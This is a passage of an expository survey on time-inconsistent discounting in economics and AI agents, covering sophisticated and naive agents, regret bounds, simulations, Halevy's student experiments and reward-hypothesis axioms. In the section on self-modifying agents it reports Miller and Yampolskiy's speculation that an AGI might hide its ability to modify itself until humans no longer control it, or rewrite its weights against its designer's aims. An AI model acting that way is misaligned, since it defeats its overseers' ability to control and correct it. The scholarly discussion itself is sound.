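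Later economists treated the problem as a game whose players are the same person at different dates. Tyson complains that sophistication then became the standard assumption in applied work, with little comparison of its merits with those of naivety. Sophistication is also demanding for an artificial agent, which has to know now which weights it will use at every later date.

### Postponing for ever

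Lattimore and Hutter use a version of Hutter's waiting problem that omits the first date, when stopping pays nothing. The agent can stop only once, and stopping pays 1/2 at date 1, 2/3 at date 2, 3/4 at date 3 and so on. As before, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4, now at date 3, while a naive agent whose moving window covers the current date and the next keeps postponing and never earns anything. If the naive agent can bind itself at date 1, it commits to stopping at date 2 and earns 2/3.

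For a sophisticated agent with the same window, Lattimore and Hutter use sub-game perfect equilibrium, a solution concept from game theory. A policy is such an equilibrium if the agent could never do better, judged by its weights at a given date, by changing its action at that date alone. This must hold after every history, including those the policy never leads to.

The agent's best action at any date depends on what it will do at the next:

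- If it will stop tomorrow, waiting gives it a larger reward within its window, so it waits today.
- If it will wait tomorrow, any later reward falls outside its window, so it stops today.

Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate, which leaves exactly two policies: stopping at every odd date or stopping at every even date. The first gives the agent 1/2 at date 1, and the second gives it 2/3 at date 2. Waiting for ever is not an equilibrium, because at any date the agent would gain by stopping.

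Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at date 1 could choose between the two equilibria because it moves first, and that it would choose the one that pays 2/3. But all it can do at date 1 is wait, which does not guarantee that payoff. At date 2 it will stop only if it then expects to wait at date 3, and nothing it does at date 1 determines that expectation.

A known final date would remove the ambiguity, but the agent's first action would then depend on whether that date, far outside its window, is odd or even. The agent would stop on the last date, so it would wait on the date before, stop on the date before that, and keep alternating back to the start. If the last date is 1,000, the agent waits at date 1 and collects 2/3 at date 2. If the last date is 1,001, it collects 1/2 at date 1.

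Lattimore and Hutter use the same device to prove that an equilibrium exists for every collection of weights that meets their condition for optimal policies to exist. They cut the environment off at later and later final dates, find an equilibrium for each by working backwards, and show that some sequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the problem with no final date. Here the policies for even final dates converge to one equilibrium and those for odd final dates to the other. They regard the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

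Strotz described a sophisticated agent as an ordinary maximiser with some other list of weights, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is not always possible. In their counterexample, chance first sends the agent into one of two branches. The first offers the choice between 4, 1-then-3 and 1-then-1-then-3 from the start of this section. The second is the same except that 1-then-1 replaces 1-then-3. In the first branch the agent takes the 4, because if it continued it would give in to the temptation of the earlier 3. In the second branch there is no such temptation, so it continues and receives 1, 1 and 3. No single list of weights can make 4 worth more than 1, 1 and 3 in one branch and less in the other.

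A description of this kind can still work if the weights can depend on the state as well as the date. *Portfolio Time Consistency and Utility Weighted Discount Rates* (2024) gives an example from a problem of investment and consumption. The sophisticated strategy in that problem is the same as the one that a different agent, whose discount rate varies with both the date and the state, would precommit to.

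### How much a small inconsistency can cost

The moving window is a drastic case, since each day one date enters the window at full weight. Lattimore and Hutter also ask what happens to a naive agent whose weights change only slightly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let Δₖ measure how far the list changes between dates k and k + 1: for every date from k + 1 onwards, take the difference between the two weights, ignore its sign, and add up the results. The agent's regret is the value it loses, by the weights of date 1, compared with carrying out its first plan. They prove that

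regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁,

where t is the first date from which no policy can expect to earn more than ε, again by the weights of date 1.

To see why, let Lₖ be the agent's loss from date k onwards by the weights of date k. Its action at date k is the right one by those weights, so any loss comes later. From date k + 1 it uses the next list. The rewards of two policies differ by at most 1 at each date, so replacing one list with the next changes the difference in value between them by at most Δₖ. Therefore

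Lₖ ≤ Δₖ + Lₖ₊₁.

Applying this from date 1 up to date t gives the bound. The errors add up but never multiply.

Suppose an agent uses the weights 0.99ᵗ, and rounding errors change its list of weights by a total of one millionth at each step. With ε = 0.001, t is 1,146 and the regret is at most about 0.002, compared with a largest possible return of 99, so rounding errors of this size cannot make the agent postpone forever.

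The lists have to be compared on a common scale. If an exponential discounter resets the weight of the current date to 1 every day, each list differs from the next by a total of exactly 1, even though the agent is consistent. Multiplying each list by a suitable constant reduces every difference Δₖ to zero without changing the agent's choices.

The bound also covers programs that look only N dates ahead. Such a program uses a consistent list of weights but cuts it off N dates from the present. Each step adds one more date, so the bound is the total weight of roughly the N dates beyond the first cut-off. With weights 0.9ᵗ and N = 50, the regret is at most about 0.05, out of a possible 9. Measured with the full weights instead of the shortened list, the loss could be larger by about another 0.05. Both figures go to zero as N grows, for any weights with a finite sum.

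The bound is useless for the agent with the two-date window, because the agent's changes add up to 2 while the most it could lose is 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret almost reaches the bound, so a better proof could not lower it in general.

### Simulations with three kinds of weights

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests such agents in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. The agent, AIµ, knows its environment exactly, so its behaviour depends only on its discount weights and planning method. At each step, it can either take a reward of 4 and return to the start of a chain, or move one place along the chain. The first five consecutive moves give no reward, and the sixth gives 1,000.

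The agent planned by tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the more promising ones. With geometric and hyperbolic weights, it used 10,000 samples and looked 10 steps ahead. With power weights, Lamont and colleagues needed 100,000 samples to get stable choices, and they shortened the lookahead to 7 steps, the minimum for the agent to detect the large reward. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

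| Weights | Behaviour over 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ up to 0.4 | always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ below 1.8 | always goes for the 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | always takes the 4, always plans to start on the chain next | 792 |
| Hyperbolic, κ above 1.8 | always takes the 4 | 792 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then goes for the 1,000 more and more often | 15,412 |

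The hyperbolic agent uses the weights 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), where κ multiplies the delay, and the power agent uses t^(−β). At κ = 1.8 the hyperbolic agent made the same plan at every step: take the reward of 4 once more, then make the six moves to the reward of 1,000. All 200 of its actions were inconsistent. At the other values of κ tested, between 1 and 3, it showed no inconsistent actions, which the theorem allows. The geometric and power agents showed no inconsistency either, although at γ = 0.5 the geometric agent switched erratically between the two rewards.

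The power agent's discount weights alone would not produce its late switch, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to its growing horizon. At date 1, the agent values 1,000 received at date 6 at about 164, and taking the 4 on all six dates at less than 10, so an exact planner would start on the chain at once. The weights alone do not explain the hyperbolic threshold either. At κ = 1.8, the 1,000 is worth 100 if the agent starts now and about 85 if it starts one step later, so an exact planner would not give up 15 to gain 4. It would begin to procrastinate only when κ is around 8. The values at which behaviour changed must therefore depend heavily on the approximate planner or its implementation. The runs do show an agent that procrastinates for ever, but they are poor evidence of how patient a given κ or β makes an agent.

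### Why an agent might rewrite its weights

People can bind themselves only from outside, with contracts and savings clubs, but a program might be able to change its own discount weights. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks, that starts with the discount weights 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay.

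On Monday this agent learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. By Monday's weights the options are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it will take the 16. If the agent is sophisticated, it knows on Monday that its choice will change and would like to prevent that.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued that advanced systems would tend to protect their utility functions, because an agent whose goals changed would do less to achieve its present ones. He allowed exceptions in dealings with others. For example, an agent might give itself a dislike of yielding to blackmail if potential blackmailers could see the change. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception to the agent's own future. If an agent has inconsistent preferences, its later selves will want something else, so it may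 gain by changing what they want.

The change they propose is to replace 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the agent rewrote itself. As time passes, the delay t to a given event shrinks by one each period and m grows by one, so their sum stays the same. The delay weights have become calendar weights, counted from the day of the rewrite. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, then on Tuesday the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and it waits as planned.

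*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic* explains why this works. Hyperbolic discounting produces inconsistency only because its discount rate varies and it always measures time from the present. The rewrite keeps the varying rate but measures time from a fixed starting point.

The agent gains consistency but gives up a time-homogeneous utility. If it can have 16 now or 30 tomorrow on the Monday of the rewrite, it takes the 16, because the options are worth 16 and 15. If it gets the same offer on Tuesday, they are worth 8 and 10, so it waits. Like an agent with power weights, it grows more patient. Tomorrow counts half as much as today on the day of the rewrite, and 99 per cent as much after a hundred days. abramdemski (2012) had already predicted in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its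 curve to one point in time, so that its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life.

The agent can do no better than this rewrite, judged by the weights it has on Monday. An agent with one fixed utility function sticks to its best plan, so the rewrite achieves everything precommitment could. It also avoids much of the drawback that Strotz saw in precommitment, because the agent fixes how it will judge outcomes but can still change its actions in response to new information.

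An agent may rewrite its weights in a way that suits it at the time but does not suit its designer. Suppose the agent with the two-date window freezes its weights at date 1. It then collects 2/3 at date 2, which is better than postponing for ever. But its frozen weights are zero from date 3 onwards, so it has no reason to do anything from then on. At date 1 the agent does not object to this, because it gives those dates no weight.

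### When the argument fails

A naive agent has no reason to rewrite its weights, because it expects to carry out its plans anyway. An exponential discounter has no reason to either, because its later choices already agree with its present weights. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a self-modifying agent of a certain kind will not change its utility function or its discounting. The agent judges each possible change by its present values and makes it only if it is a strict improvement. This result conflicts with Miller and Yampolskiy's argument only if the agent expects its later selves to act against those values. An exponential discounter whose γ is too low may lose utility by its designer's standard, but it has no reason to change γ. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) bounds such a loss with a single proof for agents that can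 modify themselves and agents that can't.

The agent must also be able to make the change safely. Miller and Yampolskiy note that its creators may have blocked access to its utility function. The LessWrong article *preference stability* adds that a less advanced agent may not understand which changes to its code would preserve its preferences, even if it would want to make them.

Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why an agent that could rewrite itself might refuse or delay doing so. It might dislike altering its utility function, or fear that the change would sacrifice other goals. It might find it easier to constrain its later selves by leaving them fewer resources, less information or less intelligence, though this is risky if they will face situations it can't foresee. It might hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it. Or it might have something more urgent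 to do, such as claiming distant resources before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach.

Miller and Yampolskiy hold that an agent cannot, by definition, accept a later choice that its present utility function ranks lower. That follows if the utility function contains only weighted rewards, but an agent could also value being free at each date to act on the wishes it has then, and by that standard freezing today's weights would be a loss. "Protecting the utility function" is also ambiguous, because an agent that keeps the formula 1/(1 + t) will change its ranking of dated rewards, and it can keep today's ranking only by changing the formula. abramdemski describes an opposite way to become consistent, in which the present self gives way by accepting that it will always discount steeply and adopting one constant rate.

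Calendar weights also need a clock, and Miller and Yampolskiy point out that under relativity two clocks can record different elapsed times. Suppose the agent sends a copy of itself on a fast journey that takes 100 years at home but only 10 for the copy, and both use 1/(1 + t + m) with time in years. When the copy returns, it values next year at 11/12 of this year, while the original values it at 101/102. They started with the same preferences but now disagree about how long to wait. Two exponential discounters with the same γ would still agree, because elapsed time does not affect their rankings.

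Fixed weights raise another problem if the agent thinks it might affect the past. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, the present has roughly 0.1 per cent of the weight of the starting date. If the agent gives time travel a probability of 0.1 per cent, the post argues, it should devote itself to finding a way back, and at the start it would have wanted its later self to do so. A commenter replied that the relevant probability is that of the agent's own search succeeding, which may be far smaller. The post proposes continually lowering the weights of past dates, perhaps to zero, and compensating the agent in utility for each change. The weights of future dates do not change, so the agent's plans for the future stay consistent.

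## 2015 to 2024: time consistency separated from stationarity and time invariance

Researchers who study discounting usually ask people all their questions on one day. To conclude from the answers that someone will later change her mind, they have to make an assumption about how her later preferences relate to her present ones. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) stated this assumption precisely and tested it on students.

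### Three properties, any two of which imply the third

As in Fishburn and Rubinstein's work, an option is a pair (x, t), a payment of x at date t. Write (x, t) ∼ₖ (y, u) if a person deciding at date k is indifferent between x at date t and y at date u. Now take two decision dates, j and a later date k, and two delays, a and b. There are three comparisons to consider:

- A: (x, j + a) ∼ⱼ (y, j + b)
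- B: (x, k + a) ∼ⱼ (y, k + b)
- C: (x, k + a) ∼ₖ (y, k + b)

For example, let j be today and k the same day four weeks from now. In A, a person compares $100 today with $105 next week. In B, she still decides today, but between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five. In C, the four weeks have passed and she compares the same two payments as in B. Halevy's properties each link two of these comparisons, for all payments, dates and delays:

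- Stationarity: A holds exactly when B does. Postponing both payments equally makes no difference.
- Time invariance: A holds exactly when C does. She judges payments by their delay in the same way at every decision date.
- Time consistency: B holds exactly when C does. She judges the same two dated payments in the same way at both decision dates.

Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, because if A is equivalent to both B and C, then B is equivalent to C. Any other two of the properties imply the third in the same way, so nobody's preferences can have exactly two of them.

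Discount weights are time invariant if they depend only on delay, and time consistent if they depend only on the reward's calendar date, apart from a common scale. A person with both properties is also stationary, which is how Strotz arrived at the exponential form. The next table shows that a person can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Each entry is the weight of a reward divided by the weight of the same reward one step earlier.

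| Weights | A: date 2 against date 1, decided at date 1 | B: date 6 against date 5, decided at date 1 | C: date 6 against date 5, decided at date 5 | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ⁻ᵏ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | all three |
| Exponential, but γ falls from 0.95 at date 1 to 0.8 at date 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | stationary only |
| 1/(1 + 0.2(t − k)) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 | invariant only |
| 1/t² | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | consistent only |

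An experimenter who asks every question on date 1 sees only columns A and B. In both the hyperbolic and power rows, the person is more willing to wait when the wait is further off. The experimenter would need column C to see that only one of these two people will change her mind.

### What students chose, and what they chose again

Halevy needed participants who would return so that he could observe all three comparisons. He recruited first-year students in weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, who had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort.

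Each student filled in lists of choices between $100 and a payment one week later, which rose from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The line where she switched to the later payment shows how much she required to wait a week. One list offered the $100 immediately and another offered it in four weeks. After those four weeks, she again filled in a list that offered $100 immediately. Parallel lists offered a choice between $10 and a payment of $9.90 to $11 one week later.

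The students knew they would choose twice and that a coin would decide which set of answers about weeks four and five counted, so they had a reason to repeat their first answers as a hedge. In a second experiment, with new students and a gap of five weeks, Halevy therefore didn't tell them what the later session would contain, and only their later answers determined the later payment. In both experiments, he paid a few students in each tutorial from the $100 lists and the rest from the $10 lists.

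He analysed 117 students from the first experiment and 59 from the second. The table counts a student as having a property if the two relevant switching points on the $100 lists were exactly equal.

| Property | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 56 (48%) | 25 (42%) |
| Stationary | 66 (56%) | 34 (58%) |
| Time-invariant | 53 (45%) | 28 (47%) |
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
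| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

A student who hesitates over a single dollar fails the test of exact equality. If switching points may differ by $1, the consistent share rises to about 60 per cent in the first experiment and 56 per cent in the second. Halevy's summary that at least half of the students were consistent depends on this allowance, unless one excludes the most impatient students.

The students' answers on a single day were a poor guide to their later choices. In the first experiment, 25 of the 66 stationary students changed their answers after four weeks, and 15 of the 51 non-stationary students kept theirs. Using stationarity as a test of time consistency would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. The usual account of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person's delay weights stay the same and the person becomes impatient when a payment is close, fits only 3 students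 in the first experiment and 5 in the second.

Many students were not time-invariant. In the first experiment, the average switching point for an immediate $100 rose from $103.68 to $104.92 over the four weeks. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash. Twenty-five students always chose the immediate payment on at least one of the two lists that offered $100 at once, and only 4 of them were time-invariant. Of the other students, 55 per cent were consistent on the strict test. But a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation, because 15 of the 53 stationary students outside this group also changed their answers.

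Decision theorists don't count a change of plan as inconsistent if it responds to new information, such as a student discovering in week four that she is out of money. Halevy classified students by their choices alone and says he cannot separate the possible reasons for them. So fewer students may have changed their minds without new information than the table suggests.

The experiment shows that researchers cannot assume invariance, at least among students choosing over modest sums and waits of a week. It can't settle whether a rational person must be invariant or stationary. A trader could not have exploited the 15 students who violated stationarity but kept their plans, and whether a preference is a mistake does not depend on how many people share it.

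### Consistency for whole plans

Drouhin moved from single payments to a person who plans her spending over a whole lifetime. Her satisfaction from spending c at date t, as she judges it at decision date k, is v(c, t, k), and she maximises the total over all remaining dates. The function v can vary smoothly with both dates, so her tastes may change with age and she may judge the future differently at each decision date. Drouhin proved that she is time-consistent if and only if

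v(c, t, k) = α(k)w(c, t) + β(t, k), with α(k) > 0.

The term β does not affect her choices because it does not involve spending, and α(k) multiplies everything she can still influence by the same number. The remaining function, w(c, t), can depend on the event date in any way.

To prove that consistency requires this form, he considers how her planned spending changes when she earns interest at a rate r. Let Θ be the rate at which the marginal utility of a given level of spending falls as the date gets later, and let ρ be the rate at which it falls as spending rises. On her best plan,

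dc/dt = (r − Θ)/ρ.

A consistent person must plan the same slope at every decision date k, whatever the interest rate r. The slope rises by 1/ρ for each unit of r, so ρ cannot depend on k, and then Θ cannot either. Θ and ρ determine how the logarithm of marginal utility varies with the date and with spending. Since neither depends on k, changing the decision date can only add a constant to that logarithm, which multiplies marginal utility by the same factor, α(k), at every date and level of spending.

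Lattimore and Hutter's theorem gives the corresponding result for weights on rewards. Drouhin also lets the discount rate depend on how much the person spends. He credits an earlier result to Stuart Burness, who showed in 1976 that if a weight f(t, k) multiplies an unchanging utility function, consistency requires f to be a function of k times a function of t. This is the calendar-weight result, 35 years before Lattimore and Hutter's first paper on the subject, and Drouhin remarks that it received very little attention.

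His seasonal example shows how far such weights can be from exponential. Suppose someone enjoys things more in summer, when the days are long, and gives an event at date t the weight

(cos k + δ)/(cos t + δ), with δ > 1.

Suppose a year lasts 2π, date 0 is midwinter, and δ = 2. At midwinter, she gives the present a weight of 1 and the coming midsummer a weight of 3. At midsummer, she gives the present a weight of 1 and the next midwinter a weight of 1/3. She will therefore put off a treat for six months in winter but not in summer. Her preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant, but she never revises a plan, because she always gives midsummer three times the weight of midwinter.

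Hyperbolic discounting can also be time consistent, as it is for Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which counts time from the day of its rewrite. In Drouhin's example, a person of age k gives age t the weight k/t, so a 30-year-old values a reward she will receive at 60 half as much as the same reward now.

The theorem also changes how one should read Strotz, who let satisfaction depend on the date in any way. For this reason, Drouhin calls the exponential in Strotz's general result a "mathematical artefact". The exponential restricts choices only if one also assumes that satisfaction does not vary with the date.

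### An unknown risk

An agent with no preference about timing can acquire weights similar to k/t from its beliefs, so these weights are less contrived than they may look. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from the risk that a future reward will never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates this risk with an animal whose food store a rival may raid and a lender whose debtor may default.

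A known, constant risk works like Shapley's chance of stopping and gives exponential discounting. If λ is its rate, called the hazard rate, the reward survives to date t with probability exp(−λt). Sozou's change was to make λ constant but unknown. Let the agent's initial beliefs about λ have the density (1/κ)exp(−λ/κ), whose mean is κ. The probability that the reward survives to date t is the average of exp(−λt) over these beliefs:

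∫ (1/κ) exp(−λ/κ) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt),

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. An average of exponential curves has produced a hyperbola. High hazard rates account for most of the early losses, so whatever survives for long probably faces a low one.

Now suppose the reward is still there at date k. The probability that it survives to date t is the chance of lasting to t divided by the chance of lasting to k:

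[1/(1 + κt)] / [1/(1 + κk)] = (1 + κk)/(1 + κt).

The decision date appears only in the numerator, which scales every future weight equally. These are calendar weights, so the agent is time-consistent. The weights aren't time-invariant, because the expected hazard rate falls from κ at date 0 to κ/(1 + κk) at date k.

With κ = 0.2 a day, this agent starts with the same weights as the hyperbolic agent, so it also plans to wait for 110 on day 31 rather than take 100 on day 30. The hyperbolic agent took the 100 when day 30 came, but this agent waits, because by then it expects a hazard rate of only about 0.029 a day and values the 110 at 106.9. Because the two agents have the same weights on day 0, an experimenter who questioned them only on that day could not tell them apart. Both would take 100 at once over 110 the next day.

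"Date" here means how long this particular risk has been running. If a stranger makes the agent a new offer on day 30 and the agent knows nothing about his reliability, its beliefs start again from κ and it chooses 100 immediately over 110 the next day. Someone who is mostly offered new promises could therefore seem impatient in every new choice and still carry out each of her plans.

The result doesn't depend on these particular beliefs. In *Diminishing Impatience*, Halevy (2005) proved that if S(t) is the probability of surviving to date t, updating on survival to date k divides every later probability by S(k), whatever the shape of S. Risk of any kind therefore leaves plans consistent, as long as the agent updates by the rules of probability and any further discounting by delay is exponential. Such an agent is more patient about waits further in the future if and only if the hazard rate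 falls over time.

Death itself does not fit this easily, since human death rates rise with age after childhood. Halevy shows that the expected rate can still fall if people don't know how frail they are, because living longer suggests that one is robust. If the risk for a person of given frailty grows in proportion to exp(bt), and initial beliefs about frailty are exponentially distributed with mean κ, the expected rate falls when b is below κ. Adult death rates rise by about 9 per cent a year, so for the expected rate to fall under these beliefs, a person's expected initial risk of death would have to be above 9 per cent a year. Broken promises are a more plausible source of a falling risk. Halevy cites work by Alvin Mahrer, who found that children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more trust in the person making the promise.

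Some of the students who were consistent but not stationary may have doubted on the first day that the experimenter would pay, but expected to trust him if he was still paying after four weeks. That would explain only those who were more patient about the distant wait, 8 of the 15 in the first experiment. For others, Halevy suggests a rising risk, such as the chance of missing tutorials towards the end of term.

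An unknown hazard cannot explain why people change their minds. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on her tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, she puts it off. Sozou's model predicts that she will stick to her decision with the same resolve throughout, because the ratio between the weights of the two dates is (1 + κt)/(1 + κu), with t for 1 April and u for 15 April, and it does not change as time passes. Dasgupta and Maskin go too far when they claim that the model predicts a growing resolve to do the work early.

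Dasgupta and Maskin explain how changing one's mind can be the right response to events. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush but not both, and either fruit may ripen early. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 12.5 and due on day 10. Judged from the start, each fruit has about an 8 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before it is due, and crows strip the bushes at a rate of 0.1 a day. At the start the blackberries are worth about 7.2 to the bird and the raspberries 6.8. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the blackberries are worth 8.7 and the raspberries 9.1, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance has fallen as the days have passed. An observer who ignored the fact that nothing had ripened would wrongly call the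 bird inconsistent.

### Wine today, wine in ten days

In the tax and berry examples, the options stay the same while the agent's beliefs about them may change. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a different difficulty, which arises even when the agent is certain of everything. Schwarz imagines someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not two days in a row. She had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so she would like one today. She also knows that she will drink wine in nine days, so she would rather not have any in ten.

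Postponing the choice by ten days reverses her preference, which violates stationarity. When day 10 comes, she still doesn't want wine that day, so she is consistent. By Halevy's theorem she can't be time-invariant, and she does prefer wine now on day 0 but not on day 10. Her tastes haven't changed, but invariance, as defined for single outcomes, compares "wine now" on two days without regard to what she drank the day before.

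Schwarz concludes that preferences like hers must range over whole histories, including the past. If one redefines invariance for such histories, consistency and invariance no longer imply stationarity. They imply only that her rankings would not change if her entire life, including yesterday's drinks and tomorrow's, shifted along the calendar. Moving one glass alone can still change her rankings.

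Halevy states in a footnote that his paper places no separability restrictions on preferences, so the value of an outcome may depend on what happens at other dates. Schwarz thinks this is false. The proof needs no such restriction, because it uses only the three equivalences between A, B and C. But to apply the theorem to the wine drinker, we have to describe her preference for wine on a given day without mentioning the rest of her week, which makes sense only if the rest doesn't matter. Fishburn and Rubinstein allowed a reading in which the person receives nothing at any other date. This removes the ambiguity, but hardly any real choices are like that. The students in the experiment, for example, had rent and other expenses in week four that they did not have in week one.

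### An argument from temporal neutrality

If stationarity is not the same as consistency, exponential discounting needs a new defence. A trader can profit from someone who changes her mind, but not from someone who gives non-stationary answers on one day and then sticks to them. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* tries to base this defence on an old philosophical view, whose supporters include Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, that a benefit's position in time should not in itself affect how much one cares about it.

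The argument uses John McTaggart's 1908 distinction between ordering events as past, present and future and ordering them as earlier and later. "Carter's presidency is in the future" was true when Nixon was president and is false now, but "Nixon was president before Carter" stays true as time passes. Neutrality can therefore mean two things. Tensed neutrality is the view that an event's position relative to the present should not matter. Someone who accepts it keeps the same ranking of two dated rewards as they get closer, so she is time-consistent. Tenseless neutrality is the view that an event's calendar date should not matter. Someone who accepts it treats a given delay the same way at every date, so she is time-invariant. By Halevy's theorem, someone who accepts both has stationary preferences, and Fishburn and Rubinstein's remaining axioms then make her discounting exponential.

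The first premise has well-known critics. People's tastes change, and it isn't obviously irrational to stop liking chocolate ice cream and prefer coffee, so the paper suggests that the argument may cover only people with stable preferences. It also questions how much the threat of exploitation proves. Suppose someone discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99 per cent. A trader could in principle exploit her, but it is hard to call her irrational if she has good reason to think no such trader exists.

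The second premise is harder to accept. People have birthdays, meetings and deadlines, and *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* concedes that invariance "isn't remotely plausible" on its face. One reply is that invariance should only rule out caring about dates for their own sake. The paper doubts that anyone can separate this part of a preference from the rest. For example, a person who skips a baseball game because the stadium is too far away may really mind the traffic, and may have no separate dislike of distance.

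The paper prefers a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, which is to count champagne on one's birthday as a different good from champagne on another day. The date then belongs to the outcome, and the discount weights no longer have to represent it. This preserves invariance but removes most of the conclusion's content. Changing weights and changing rewards are interchangeable, so one can always move the date-dependent part of any calendar weights into the value of the outcome and call the rest exponential discounting. The contractor with a fixed deadline and the woman who prefers summer would both count as exponential discounters. If outcomes may include their dates without restriction, an exponential discounter can rank rewards on different dates in any way. Without any dates in the outcomes, though, invariance rules out valuing champagne more on one's birthday. A limited version might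 admit birthdays and seasons but exclude bare dates, so that an agent that uses 1/t² from an arbitrary starting point would still violate invariance. But that version relies on the separation that the paper considers hopeless.

Schwarz's wine drinker raises a problem even for someone who accepts both premises. She is neutral about both where the present falls and what the calendar date is, and moving her whole life by a month would change none of her rankings, yet she violates stationarity. The derivation reaches stationarity only by applying neutrality to single outcomes, which assumes that their value does not depend on what comes before and after. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes this assumption at the start by using a discounted sum of separate satisfactions. It therefore gives a reason to use exponential weights within such a sum, but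 no reason to adopt the sum.

The premises also don't fix the discount rate, which could be zero or even negative. Rawls held that whether an event comes earlier or later is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it, and someone who agrees will not discount for time alone. To require a zero rate, the paper considers a stricter neutrality, under which a person who prefers a red car to a blue one must prefer it even if the blue car comes today and the red one in a hundred years. The paper's formula for this condition is too weak, because it compares two outcomes that arrive on the same date, and every exponential discounter satisfies it. The car example does require a zero rate. To justify a positive exponential rate, a person must therefore think that the length of time between two rewards may matter, but that neither the present nor the calendar date should.

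## 2017 to 2025: which axioms yield a fixed discount factor in reinforcement learning

The argument from temporal neutrality supports exponential weights in a discounted sum without justifying the sum itself. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, several researchers have tried to derive both the sum and its discount factor from assumptions about preferences. They wanted to test what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward.

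They start from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theory concerns lotteries, which here give each of several trajectories some probability. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, when it gets C otherwise in both cases.
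- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, one can assign a utility to every trajectory so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The four axioms do not restrict how utility depends on time, because the agent may assign any number to any trajectory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that one can always define the reward at each step as the change in utility. These rewards add up to the trajectory's utility without discounting, but each may depend on everything that has happened so far. Further axioms are needed for each reward to depend only on the latest step and for one constant γ to discount the rewards that follow.

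### A discount factor that varies from step to step

In 2017 Martha White proposed a way of specifying tasks in which the discount factor can change with every transition, that is, with every step from one state to the next by way of an action. Her reasons were practical, according to Pitis. Write e for a step, r(e) for its reward and m(e) for its discount factor, which we can call a multiplier because it multiplies the value of everything that comes later. The return from a sequence of steps e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on is then

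r(e₁) + m(e₁)r(e₂) + m(e₁)m(e₂)r(e₃) + …

Bowling and colleagues adopt White's formula because it covers several kinds of task. The return is the plain sum of the rewards if every multiplier is 1, and the usual discounted return if every multiplier is the same number below 1. For a chess program that plays one game after another, the multiplier can be 1 during a game and 0 at the end, so that the return for each move depends only on the result of the current game.

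A variable multiplier also allows preferences that no constant γ can represent. Suppose a traveller can walk to a town or take the train. In town she can go to a festival, worth 10 to her, or a museum, worth 6. The walk is worth 4 in itself but leaves her tired, so whatever she does next is worth half as much. The train ride is worth 1 and has a multiplier of 0.9.

| Journey | Festival | Museum |
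|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 | 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 |
| Train | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 |

She prefers to take the train to the festival but to walk to the museum. With a constant γ, each destination would add the same amount to either journey, so she would have to prefer the same journey in both cases. No constant γ can fit her preferences with the original states, but one could if the state included her tiredness and the festival had two different rewards.

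### Pitis's axioms and the origin of the multiplier

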